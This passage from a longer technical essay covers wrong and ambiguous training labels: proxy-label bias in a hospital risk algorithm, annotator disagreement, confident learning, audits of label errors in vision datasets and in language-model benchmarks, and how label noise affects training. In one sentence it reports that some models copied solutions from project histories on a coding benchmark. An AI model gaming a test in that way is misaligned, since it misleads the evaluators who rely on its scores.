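The best-documented case of a wrong construct comes from American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that picks out patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year. The program used a year of insurance claims, without the patient's race, to produce a risk score for the next year. At the hospital studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered whether to enroll those above the 55th. The hospital wanted to find the patients with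 the greatest health needs, but the developers had used each patient's total medical cost as the training label.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The program was fair when judged by its label, cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia. Their costs didn't reflect this because less money was spent on their care. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to distrust and discrimination.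 They simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold for automatic selection with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of scores when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The patients chosen by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model, so it was worse at finding expensive patients. But they accounted for 14.8% of active chronic conditions, compared with 10.5%. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients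 had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label combining health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The costs were well measured, and no annotator had made a mistake or disagreed with another. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because a better prediction of cost would still have ranked sick Black patients too low. The new labels are also proxies. A chronic condition enters the record only if a doctor diagnoses it, so people who see doctors less may still look healthier than they are.

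*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sets out what developers have to assume in such cases. It uses Y\* for the outcome people care about and Y for the recorded proxy. Developers choose a measurement model that links Y to Y\*, often without noticing, and then train a prediction model. They can test the predictions on data held back from training, but those data contain only Y and can't confirm the link to Y\*, so the link has to rest on assumptions. Five of the methods the paper reviews assume that Y and Y\* are equal. Latent class analysis, which combines several proxies, assumes that the proxies are independent of each other once the true outcome is fixed. Medical cost and number of appointments would fail that condition, since poor access to care lowers both.

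More assumptions are needed when past decisions affected the outcome. Suppose the carmaker labels a scene "hazardous" if a near miss followed. Attentive drivers slow down for the child behind the van, no near miss follows, and the carmaker labels the scene safe. Guerdan and colleagues call this an intervention effect. They also list measurement error, selective labels (courts see rearrests only among defendants they released), selection bias (courts released some groups more readily than others) and confounding. Confounding would arise here if something the camera did not record, such as a shout, both made drivers slow down and made a near miss more likely.

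The Oracle Test, a thought experiment they recommend, takes little enough effort for any project. You imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly, then consider what would still worry you. For the hospital program, that would be nearly everything Obermeyer and colleagues found.

### Should a dataset keep the disagreement?

When people disagree about an item, the usual practice of storing only the majority answer discards information. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) measured how useful that information might be. They took the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, and collected 511,400 judgements from 2,571 people, about 51 for each image. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, records how people's answers were split for each image. For example, 40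 people might have called a blurry animal a deer and 11 a horse. They trained eight kinds of neural network on these proportions, and on single labels for comparison.

Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on much less similar ones, such as zebras that the model should call horses. The larger gain was in how the models spread their confidence. On the dissimilar images, a penalty for giving the right class a low probability fell by 38%, and the models were much less confident when they were wrong. Peterson and colleagues chose pictures only 32 pixels square partly because people rarely disagree about sharp ones. The benefit may therefore be smaller for clear photographs, although distant pedestrians are often no bigger than 32 pixels square.

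Aroyo and Welty argue that disagreement among annotators is a signal. All their annotators agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expressed the relation "treats". They disagreed about a sentence saying that people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. A developer who keeps both sets of answers can give the vague sentence less weight. Plank wants projects to publish every annotator's answers, though she accepts that there is a single correct answer to questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird. For subjective tasks, this view is now largely accepted, and *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) calls treating disagreement as signal "now established".

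In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) review 346 papers and argue that projects manufacture some of their consensus, because platforms reject work that deviates from instructions and don't pay annotators for it. This is a good reason to distrust agreement scores. Their case against a single truth is less convincing as a general claim. They cite a study of tweets from Chicago in which students "consistently underestimated aggression" compared with members of the community. That is plausible, but saying that the students underestimated aggression assumes that the community members' answer was better.

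A safety engineer has a different objection. The car either brakes or it doesn't, so a requirement can't work if half the annotators would read it one way and half the other. If training data act as requirements, as Banks and Ashmore argue, somebody has to settle the borderline cases. Detailed guidelines are then legitimate because they state what the system should do, whereas in Aroyo and Welty's examples the aim is to discover what a sentence means to its readers.

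This seems right, but it doesn't justify majority votes. Let p be the probability that a shape is a person, M the harm of failing to brake for one and B the harm of braking for nothing. Braking is better when pM > (1 − p)B, that is, when

p > B / (M + B)

If missing a person (M) is 99 times as bad as braking needlessly (B), the car should brake whenever the probability that a figure is a person (p) exceeds 1%. Yet if four of ten annotators label a figure as a person and the other six label it as background, a majority vote makes it background. The share of votes is not the same as p, since one reflection could mislead several annotators, but it is evidence about p, and the carmaker loses that evidence if it stores only the majority label. It can store every answer and still write a rule that produces one required output.

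### Glass, posters and vans

Annotators rarely disagree about what a life-size figure on an advertising poster is, but how they should label it depends on the construct. The poster gets a box if "pedestrian" means a human shape, but not if it means someone who could step into the road. In the second case, the carmaker should keep such images as negative examples so that the car learns not to brake for adverts. An annotator who has watched the video may know that the figure never moves, but a detector that is given a single frame doesn't receive that information. As with Banks and Ashmore's drone, the engineers may then have to add a sensor, or else supply several frames.

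"Ignore people behind glass" would be a reasonable rule for customers in a shop, but a bad one for a bus shelter, because someone there can reach the road in two seconds. A better rule would depend on whether the person could get into the car's path before the car has passed. For the dim shape, the annotators should look at the frames before and after. If they still can't tell, the rule could require a box tagged "uncertain". The engineers could then report results on those boxes separately instead of leaving them out of the scoring, which is how EuroCity Persons treats its "ignore" regions.

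Suppose a camera image shows a child's head and shoulders behind a parked van. Annotators will agree that she is a child, but they will put her feet in different places. The carmaker can ask for one box around her visible part and another around her estimated full height, with a stated tolerance for each. A second child may be completely hidden until she walks out three frames later. An annotator who has seen the later frames could truthfully label her in the earlier image, but the detector would then have to find someone who isn't visible in it. If the annotator gives her a separate "hidden" tag, the engineers can leave her out of the detector's score and still count her when they decide how fast the car may pass a parked van.

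## How common are wrong labels, and how are they found?

Checking every label again can cost as much as labelling the data in the first place, so auditors usually let a program pick out suspects and ask people to look only at those. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, did this for ten of the most widely used test sets of the time. Five crowd workers looked at each suspect and chose between the original label, the program's alternative, both and neither. If fewer than three of the five accepted the original label, it counted as an error. The workers checked every suspect in eight of the sets and a random sample in the two largest. Six of the ten results were:

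| Test set | Content | Suspects checked | Confirmed errors | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny pictures in ten classes | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 classes | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |

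The average error rate across all ten datasets was 3.3%. Not all of these errors are clear mistakes. Of the 2,916 errors in ImageNet, the workers chose the program's suggested label for 1,428, said both labels fitted for 597, said neither fitted for 293, and reached no majority for 598.

The rates are also too low, because nobody had checked the images that the program didn't flag. In a second check, experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, spending about a minute on each compared with the crowd workers' five seconds. They found labeling faults in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since the program had left 89% of ImageNet unflagged, the true rate is nearer 20% than 6%. However, more than half of the faulty unflagged images fitted two labels, and only 3.2% of all unflagged images had a single alternative label that was clearly better.

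### Confident learning

The program behind this audit used the method from *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019), which combines several older ideas. It relies on a model trained on mostly correct labels, which will often predict a different label when the given one is wrong. Suppose the carmaker cuts 1,000 patches from its images, 200 labelled "pedestrian" and 800 labelled "background".

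The engineers first split the patches into four parts. They train a model on three parts, use it to compute probabilities for the fourth, and repeat this until every patch has out-of-sample probabilities, meaning probabilities from a model that was not trained on that patch. A model that was trained on the patch could have memorised a wrong label and would then reproduce it.

Next they set a threshold for each class. The threshold for "pedestrian" is the average probability of "pedestrian" over all the patches with that label, say 0.80. The threshold for "background", found in the same way, is 0.90. A patch counts as probably a pedestrian if its probability for that class is at least 0.80, whatever its label. So a patch labelled "background" with a probability of 0.85 for "pedestrian" is a suspect. A patch with 0.60 for "pedestrian" and 0.40 for "background" reaches neither threshold and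 drops out of the count. (With more than two classes, a patch can pass several thresholds, and then the class with the highest probability wins.) The result is a matrix of given labels against estimated true ones:

| | Probably a pedestrian | Probably background | Below both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "pedestrian" (200) | 114 | 6 | 80 |
| Labelled "background" (800) | 16 | 624 | 160 |

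The engineers then scale up the first two columns so that each row adds up to its full total again. The 114 and 6 become 190 and 10, and the 16 and 624 become 20 and 780. This gives an estimate of 30 wrong labels in 1,000. Of these, 20 are real pedestrians labeled "background", out of an estimated 210 real pedestrians.

Finally, the engineers rank the patches by margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. The suspect patch above has a margin of 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70. The engineers send the 30 patches with the lowest margins to reviewers.

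The separate thresholds help with rare classes. If the model gives pedestrians an average probability of only 0.40, a patch labelled "background" with a probability of 0.45 for "pedestrian" is suspect, even though the model gives "background" a higher probability. Comparing the label only with the most likely class would miss it.

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang proved that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others if the model's probabilities are close enough to ideal ones and the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class. The second condition is doubtful for the carmaker, because annotators would have to overlook a man in plain view as often as a child behind a van. The method's accuracy on natural errors also varies. Crowd workers confirmed about half of the labels it flagged on average across the ten test sets, but only a fifth of those in CIFAR-10. *Understanding Intrinsic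 Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the errors that confident learning produces and those that people recognise.

### Do corrected labels change the winner?

Northcutt and colleagues used their corrected test sets to compare 34 ImageNet models. Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking over the whole test set, but nearly reversed it on the 1,428 images with an agreed new label. NASNet-large, a big model, ranked first on these images under the original labels and 29th under the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Larger models seem to have learned patterns in the wrong labels and repeated them on new images.

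"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" imitated a noisier dataset by removing correctly labelled images from the ImageNet test set at random. When this had raised the share of mislabelled images from 2.9% to about 9%, ResNet-18 beat the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, so anyone choosing by the original labels would have picked the worse model.

The way the images were chosen may partly explain the size of this reversal. The program used a ResNet-50 to find ImageNet images that might be mislabeled, and the 1,428 included only those for which the workers preferred the model's label. Models similar to ResNet-50 should do well on such images, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second. The experiment shows that wrong labels can make a better model rank below a worse one, but it is not good evidence of how often this happens.

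### Missing people and cars

Confident learning only checks existing labels, so it cannot find a pedestrian whom the annotator overlooked. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, describe objects that annotators missed as the worst errors in data for autonomous vehicles. Engineers had looked for errors with handwritten rules called assertions, such as a rule that the box around a car should not briefly disappear. Kang and colleagues built a program that learns what is normal from existing labels.

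One program looks for missing labels in recordings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A trained detector proposes boxes in every frame, and the program links boxes that overlap from one frame to the next into a track. It discards every track that already has a human label. It then scores the volumes and speed of each remaining track by how closely they match those of previously labelled cars, trucks, pedestrians and motorcycles, and ranks the tracks by the average logarithm of their scores. For a truck that appears in two frames, the two volumes might score 0.37 and 0.39 and the speed 0.21, which gives an average of −1.17. Tracks with the highest averages go to the top of the auditors' list, because an unlabelled track with the volume and speed of a truck is probably a truck that somebody missed.

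Kang and colleagues tried this on 46 scenes from Lyft Level 5, a public driving dataset labelled by a commercial vendor, and found errors in 32. About 69% of the top ten suspected errors were real omissions, compared with 32% to 39% for handwritten rules. They also searched one 15-second scene of their own data exhaustively. Annotators had missed 24 objects, and the program found 18 of them, though one scene is too little to establish a general detection rate. The program also found a motorcycle close to the car, visible for less than a second, that an internal audit had missed.

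The audit closest to the carmaker's problem covers the pedestrians in KITTI, an established driving dataset. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had 1,497 of its images relabelled from scratch. Several people drew a box around every human they could see, and then many others answered short questions about each box, such as whether it contained a real human and what they were doing. The original labels included 896 pedestrians. The new labels showed 228 more that had been missed and 156 whose original boxes fitted badly.

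These figures leave out people under 25 pixels tall and areas that KITTI's makers had marked "don't care". Including both raises the number of missing pedestrians to 683. The number falls to 42 if the count excludes the "don't care" areas and includes only people at least 40 pixels tall on whom annotators strongly agreed. The carmaker would therefore have to decide which pedestrians matter for braking before it could say how many its annotators had missed. Corrections can also add errors. Penquitt and colleagues introduced several hundred new ones when they relied on the single question "Is the object a pedestrian?", put to eleven people per box.

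*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to all of KITTI's main classes and to three other datasets, including the street scenes of Cityscapes. The number of missing objects equalled 57% of the number of original labels in KITTI and 8% in Cityscapes. For objects at least 40 pixels tall on which annotators largely agreed, the figures fell to 2.4% and 3.6%, and among these objects badly fitting boxes outnumbered missing ones in three of the four datasets. Wrong classes were uncommon, at 2.6% or less. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) also reports many missing labels in KITTI. A manual check of 97 images with 566 boxes added 430 more, including 425 for cars, which were mostly far away, partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the picture.

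Penquitt and colleagues conclude in the four-dataset audit that model rankings stayed largely stable, but their results for KITTI look like an exception. Three detectors fine-tuned on KITTI scored between 65 and 79 points on the original labels and about 27 on the new ones. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, rose from 29 to 39 and ranked first. Part of the change probably comes from different rules about which objects to label.

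Small errors in box position can also matter. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures such errors in a few driving sequences. Adding errors of the same size to the test labels of Argoverse 2, a public dataset, lowered one detector's scores by more than the margin by which it had led that benchmark.

### Answer keys and test programs

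In written tests for language models, the labels are the answer key. MMLU, a well-known collection of multiple-choice questions, covers 57 subjects. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, including one whose answer key gave sending the American army to West Africa as the way to prevent outbreaks of Ebola.

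Gema and colleagues overstate how much removing faulty questions changed one model's virology ranking. They report that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first, but the second ranking seems to cover only ten models. Among those ten, Llama had ranked eighth before, and it then tied for first with three others. Only 43 questions remained, and the first and last models were about three questions apart.

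Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks to make what they call platinum versions. They inspected every question that at least one of several leading models got wrong, then corrected the answer key or removed the question. They found faults in 27 of 300 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and removed 352 of 600 questions about pictures from VQA v2.0. Developers had tended to blame bad labels for the last few per cent of failures and move on to harder tests. On the cleaned versions, the leading models of January 2025 still failed some very simple questions, so the label noise had been hiding real faults in the models.

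Harder tests are harder to check. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, and *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) could confirm only 668 of them as written. It revised another 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the new version. Experts made the final decisions, but repeated attempts by models helped show them where to look. Some rise in scores is expected when auditors look hardest at questions where models disagree with the answer key.

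In coding benchmarks, a model's code counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024, consists of 500 problems from real software projects, each reviewed by three engineers before release. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one case, the test required a function called "get_annotation", which the task never mentions, so correct solutions failed. The 59.4% rate applies only to the problems o3 did not solve consistently, but the 82 flawed problems mean that at least 16% of the full set is flawed.

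OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead and later audited that too. It reports in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. The engineers found tests that let incomplete code pass in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

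OpenAI no longer reports scores on SWE-bench Verified and no longer recommends SWE-Bench Pro. The ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. GSM8K had begun to disappear from model announcements by early 2025 because leading models scored around 95%. Humanity's Last Exam was still widely used in early 2026, and KITTI and Cityscapes were still widely used that September. Some developers now clean a benchmark before they use it. *Jais 3* (2026), a November report on an Arabic language model, describes an audit in which three leading models checked 15 benchmark sets and faulty items were removed before scoring.

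Removing bad questions does not always change model rankings much. *From Small to Large* (2026) used one model to audit medical test questions and a second, told to defend the published answer key. The two models rejected the key or the question in 125 of 612 cases. Without those questions, all twelve models being tested scored two to three points higher, and their ranking stayed the same except that one tie was broken.

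### Errors that nobody disagrees with

Nearly all of these audits start with labels that differ from a model's predictions. This works well for catching occasional slips, but it fails for mistakes that annotators make consistently, because the model learns them. If the carmaker's annotators label nine in ten people behind glass as background, a model trained on those labels will probably give such people a low probability of being pedestrians. Confident learning will then accept the wrong labels and flag the correct ones.

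Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses any bad question on which all the models agree with the answer key, and *Jais 3* states the same limit. Models may also have seen the wrong answers in training. Gema and colleagues found that in law and formal logic, models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, which may be a sign of memorisation. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from educational testing to find wrong labels, and 81% of the items it flagged were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Among reward models, which score other models' answers, one agreed with the detected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers, so an auditor who relied on it would have approved most of those errors. Later benchmarks had also copied some wrong labels from earlier ones, so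 agreement between two benchmarks is not always independent evidence.

Methods for finding missing boxes can only propose objects that a model has detected. In the 2025 study of KITTI pedestrians by Penquitt and colleagues, the better of two detectors put a box on 260 of 330 people whom the original labels had missed or misplaced, and the other on 186. When small figures were included, up to 66% went undetected. The four-dataset audit tested three specialised methods that had done well on artificial errors. On real errors, all three did worse than simply taking the boxes that matched no label and sorting them by the detector's confidence. At its best setting on Cityscapes, this simple method found only 44% of the errors, and 72% of the boxes it flagged were false alarms.

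Using several models as judges has limits, because they often disagree and may share a mistake when they agree. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) has models from three companies review suspect labels in a dataset of human preferences between pairs of answers. All three agreed on only 48% of the pairs. One model confirmed 191 errors in the test data, at least two confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38. In *From Small to Large*, there were 94 questions on which none of the twelve models gave the key's answer and at least eight agreed on another. The auditors rejected the key or the question in 59 of these cases, and in 45 the second auditor chose the same answer as the majority. The key may well be wrong in most of them, but confirming this requires the planned review by clinicians. Ordinary programs can also share errors. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces cases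 in which the process that produced the reference answers and the one that checked them made the same mistake.

Seeing a model's suggestion first can influence human reviewers. In the four-dataset audit, annotators who saw the proposed class for kitchen objects gave it about 17 percentage points more support than annotators who did not. The audit found no such effect for KITTI.

The carmaker can reduce these problems by also having reviewers check a random sample of the images its detector did not flag, without seeing the old labels or the detector's output. Suppose the detector flags 1,000 of the 20,000 test images and reviewers confirm errors in 400. They then check a random 500 of the other 19,000 and find errors in ten, or 2%. That suggests about 380 more images with errors, nearly as many as the detector found. With only ten errors in the sample, the number could plausibly be from 200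 to 700.

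## What do wrong labels in training data do to a model?

If the carmaker's annotators overlook one pedestrian in fifty, the effect on the detector depends mostly on which ones. If they overlook a random mix of people, correct labels on similar people outvote the mistakes. If they overlook mainly wheelchair users, the detector can learn that wheelchair users are background. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, distinguish three patterns of error:

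- Under uniform noise, every example has the same chance of a wrong label, and all the wrong answers are equally likely. A software fault that scrambles one label in ten would do this.
- Under class-dependent noise, the chance depends only on the true answer. Annotators might overlook a fifth of all pedestrians but never draw a box around empty pavement.
- Under instance-dependent noise, the chance also depends on the example itself. Annotators might miss a child behind a van more often than a man in plain view.

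Human labelling mistakes are mostly instance-dependent, meaning that some examples are more likely to be mislabelled than others. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) traces faulty bounding boxes to vague rules about partly hidden objects, subjective boundaries and tired annotators. Many of the reassuring results, however, come from uniform noise, which is the easiest kind to create and analyse.

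### When errors change the best decision

Suppose the detector sorts patches into pedestrians (1) and background (0). Let q(x) be the true probability that patch x shows a pedestrian, a the chance that annotators label a pedestrian 0, and b the chance that they label background 1. A patch can get the label 1 because it shows a pedestrian and the label is right, or because it shows background and the label is wrong:

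P(noisy label = 1 given x) = (1 − a)q(x) + b(1 − q(x)) = (1 − a − b)q(x) + b

With enough data, a model that fits the labels learns this probability instead of q(x). If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, it should answer "pedestrian" when q(x) is above one half. Instead it does so when the noisy probability is above one half. As long as a + b is less than 1, that means

q(x) > (1/2 − b) / (1 − a − b)

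If a and b are equal and below one half, the right-hand side is one half, and the noise doesn't change the best decision. If a = 0.2 and b = 0, the right-hand side is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so the model rejects a patch that has a 60% chance of being a person. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues prove this result in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013).

Uniform noise does more harm when one mistake is much worse than the other. The car in the earlier example should brake at any probability above 1%. With a = b = 0.1, the noisy probability is 0.8q(x) + 0.1, which never falls below 10%, so the car would brake for everything. The engineers would have to raise the cut-off to 10.8%, which requires knowing a and b.

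Suppose that annotators leave 60% of wheelchair users unlabelled and make no other mistakes. Even for a wheelchair user in plain view, with q(x) = 1, the noisy probability is only 0.4. A model that fits the labels and uses a cut-off of one half will therefore miss every wheelchair user, even though the annotators labelled 40% of them correctly. If 80 of the 80,000 training images contain one wheelchair user each, 48 missing labels are enough to cause this. Collecting ten times as many images would not help, because annotators would then miss 480 out of 800.

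A real detector might do better, since wheelchair users have heads and shoulders like the pedestrians annotators did label. A cut-off below 0.4 would also catch them, but it would cause more false alarms elsewhere. Neither follows from the low overall error rate.

Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Where the most likely noisy label is wrong, no method that learns only from the noisy labels can guarantee good results. With two classes, the extra error in the worst case is at least half the share of such examples. They also prove that uniform noise is the only pattern of noise that leaves the best decision unchanged whatever the true probabilities are. If the right answer is never in doubt, other patterns also leave it unchanged, as long as the correct label remains the most likely for every example.

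A classifier can be accurate even when many of its training labels are wrong. In the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, a set of human labels for the CIFAR-10 pictures, 40% of the labels are wrong, but Zhu and colleagues estimate that the errors change which label is the best choice for at most 4% of pictures. They trained a simple classifier on these labels, using image features learned without any labels, and it reached 95.7% accuracy.

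### Memorising and outvoting

Neural networks can fit labels that have nothing to do with the pictures. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 training pictures random labels. One network learned to reproduce all of them, but scored 9.8% on new pictures, about what guessing among ten classes would give. With the true labels, the same network also scored 100% in training, and 85.8% on new pictures. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted them all, so a perfect training score is no evidence that the labels are right. Test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

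*Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that have memorised the same random labels still differ substantially on unseen images. It also cites earlier evidence that networks often learn simple patterns before they fit the noise, so stopping training early can help. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained a network on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images from bowel cancer, with a nominal 50% uniform label noise. Accuracy peaked at 93.8% but averaged 52.3% over the last five passes through the data.

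The success of the early phase agrees with an experiment by Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. For each correctly labelled handwritten digit, they added up to 100 examples with random labels. With 100 added, about 11 of every 101 labels were right (the original and ten by chance), and each wrong digit appeared about ten times. A network trained on this data still reached 91% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a network reached 85% with ten random labels for each correct one.

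This worked only with enough correct labels. Reaching 90% accuracy on the digits took about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Rolnick and colleagues also tried making particular wrong labels more likely than others, and accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was nearly as likely as the right one. In all these experiments the label errors depended at most on the true class and never on the particular image, so a problem like the wheelchair one could not arise.

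When Ma and colleagues made the errors depend on the image, the best accuracy on PathMNIST fell from 93.8% to 76.6% at the same nominal error rate of 50%. They trained a model on clean images and used its confusions to decide which wrong labels to assign. These errors are still artificial, and a doctor's mistakes may differ from a model's.

### Correcting for known error rates

Engineers who know a and b can cancel the errors on average without finding a single wrong label. Natarajan and colleagues do this by changing the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. Let L₁ be the penalty for the model's output if the patch shows a pedestrian, and L₀ the penalty if it shows background. With a = 0.2 and b = 0, a patch labelled "background" keeps the penalty L₀, but one labelled "pedestrian" gets 1.25L₁ − 0.25L₀. Since 80% of true pedestrians have the right label and 20% have the wrong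 one, their average penalty is

0.8(1.25L₁ − 0.25L₀) + 0.2L₀ = L₁

which is what correct labels would have given. In general, the corrected penalties are

- for the label "pedestrian": [(1 − b)L₁ − aL₀] / (1 − a − b)
- for the label "background": [(1 − a)L₀ − bL₁] / (1 − a − b)

The divisor shrinks as the labels get noisier, which magnifies random variation in the data. Still, on one artificial dataset, Natarajan and colleagues kept accuracy above 88% with 40% of the labels corrupted.

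*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the need for known error rates a bottleneck in practice. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) estimates the rates first and then corrects the loss, and the matrix from confident learning could also supply those estimates. But a single rate for each class doesn't help the wheelchair users. Suppose annotators overlook 2% of all pedestrians but 60% of those in wheelchairs. Correcting for a = 0.02 is equivalent to lowering the cut-off on the noisy probability from 0.5 to 0.49, which still misses the wheelchair users, whose probability is 0.4. Correcting their labels for a = 0.6 would lower the cut-off to 0.2 and detect them, but the engineers would already have to know which pedestrians the annotators tend to miss.

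The medical results are similar. Ma and colleagues tested two methods that estimate error rates by class. On PathMNIST with 50% instance-dependent noise, their best scores were 74.1% and 77.2%, compared with 76.6% for ordinary training.

### Clean the labels or collect more?

*Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) estimates that, for two classes and uniform noise, n examples with a share η of their labels flipped are roughly as useful as n(1 − 2η)² clean ones. At η = 0.1, the carmaker's 80,000 examples are about as useful as 51,200 clean ones. It could make up the loss by correcting every wrong label or by labelling another 45,000 examples at the same error rate. At η = 0.2, it would need 142,000 more, and correcting the labels starts to look like the better option.

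Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared two kinds of label error. They trained a small model called Laya to answer questions such as which department should handle a customer's message. A language model had written the messages and the labels, and Khan and Misri then corrupted some of the training labels. "Scattered" errors changed a label to a random wrong option, while "systematic" errors always changed it to the option that models most often confused with the right one.

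| Training examples | Labels corrupted | Accuracy on clean test items |
|---|---|---|
| 2,818 | None | 86.9% |
| 2,818 | 10%, scattered | 86.7% |
| 2,818 | 20%, scattered | 83.5% |
| 2,818 | 20%, systematic | 79.4% |
| 1,413 | None | 84.8% |
| 564 | None | 79.8% |

A model trained on half as many examples, all clean, did better than one trained on the full set with 20% scattered errors. With a fifth as many clean examples, a model did about as well as one trained on the full set with 20% systematic errors. The study is small and so are these differences. Each result with wrong labels comes from a single training run, and two runs on 564 clean examples differed by 2.3 points. Khan and Misri also used the test items to choose the systematic errors, which may exaggerate the harm.

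The noise also affected confidence. With clean labels, the model's average confidence was about 7 points above its accuracy, but with 20% scattered errors it was 12 points below. This fits the derivation above, since noise pulls high probabilities towards the middle, but the training program also calibrated the model on corrupted labels, which may have contributed. A carmaker that sets its braking cut-off by the detector's confidence would need to check for such a shift.

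Cleaning labels improves accuracy more when more of them are wrong. *Step-E* (2025) drops examples with a high loss during training, which raised accuracy by over seven percentage points on CIFAR-100N, a dataset with human labelling errors. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) corrected labels in a collection of news articles and raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on them by about 6% in relative terms, to 75.5%.

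By contrast, *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) found no improvement in the overall score from removing the apps that all three detection methods flagged, or from flipping their labels. These apps were under 1% of the data (7,598 of 870,514), so correcting them could hardly have changed an average over 261,155 test apps, and the test labels contained errors too. The result therefore doesn't rule out a benefit for some small group of apps. Removing every app that any method flagged made the score clearly worse, probably because many of those labels were correct but hard to learn.

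That danger is greatest for rare cases. Ma and colleagues tested Co-teaching, a method in which two networks pick out low-loss examples for each other, on a set of skin images with 20% instance-dependent noise. Early in training, it discarded every correctly labelled example of two of the seven classes, and its accuracy on both was zero. Correct labels in rare classes had a high loss because the networks had seen few similar examples. Such a filter might also discard the carmaker's few correctly labelled examples of wheelchair users.

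Another way to clean data is to have several people label each example. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (Cheng and Duchi, 2025) proves that combining the annotators' labels can lead to the best classifier in cases where standard training on the raw labels fails even with unlimited data. But a majority vote is right only when most of the annotators are. If each of five independent annotators has a 20% chance of missing a pedestrian, the majority will be wrong about 6% of the time. If each has a 60% chance of missing a wheelchair user, the majority will be wrong about 68% of the time, so the vote produces worse labels than a single annotator would. Penquitt and colleagues found on KITTI that poor relabelling can also do more harm than good.

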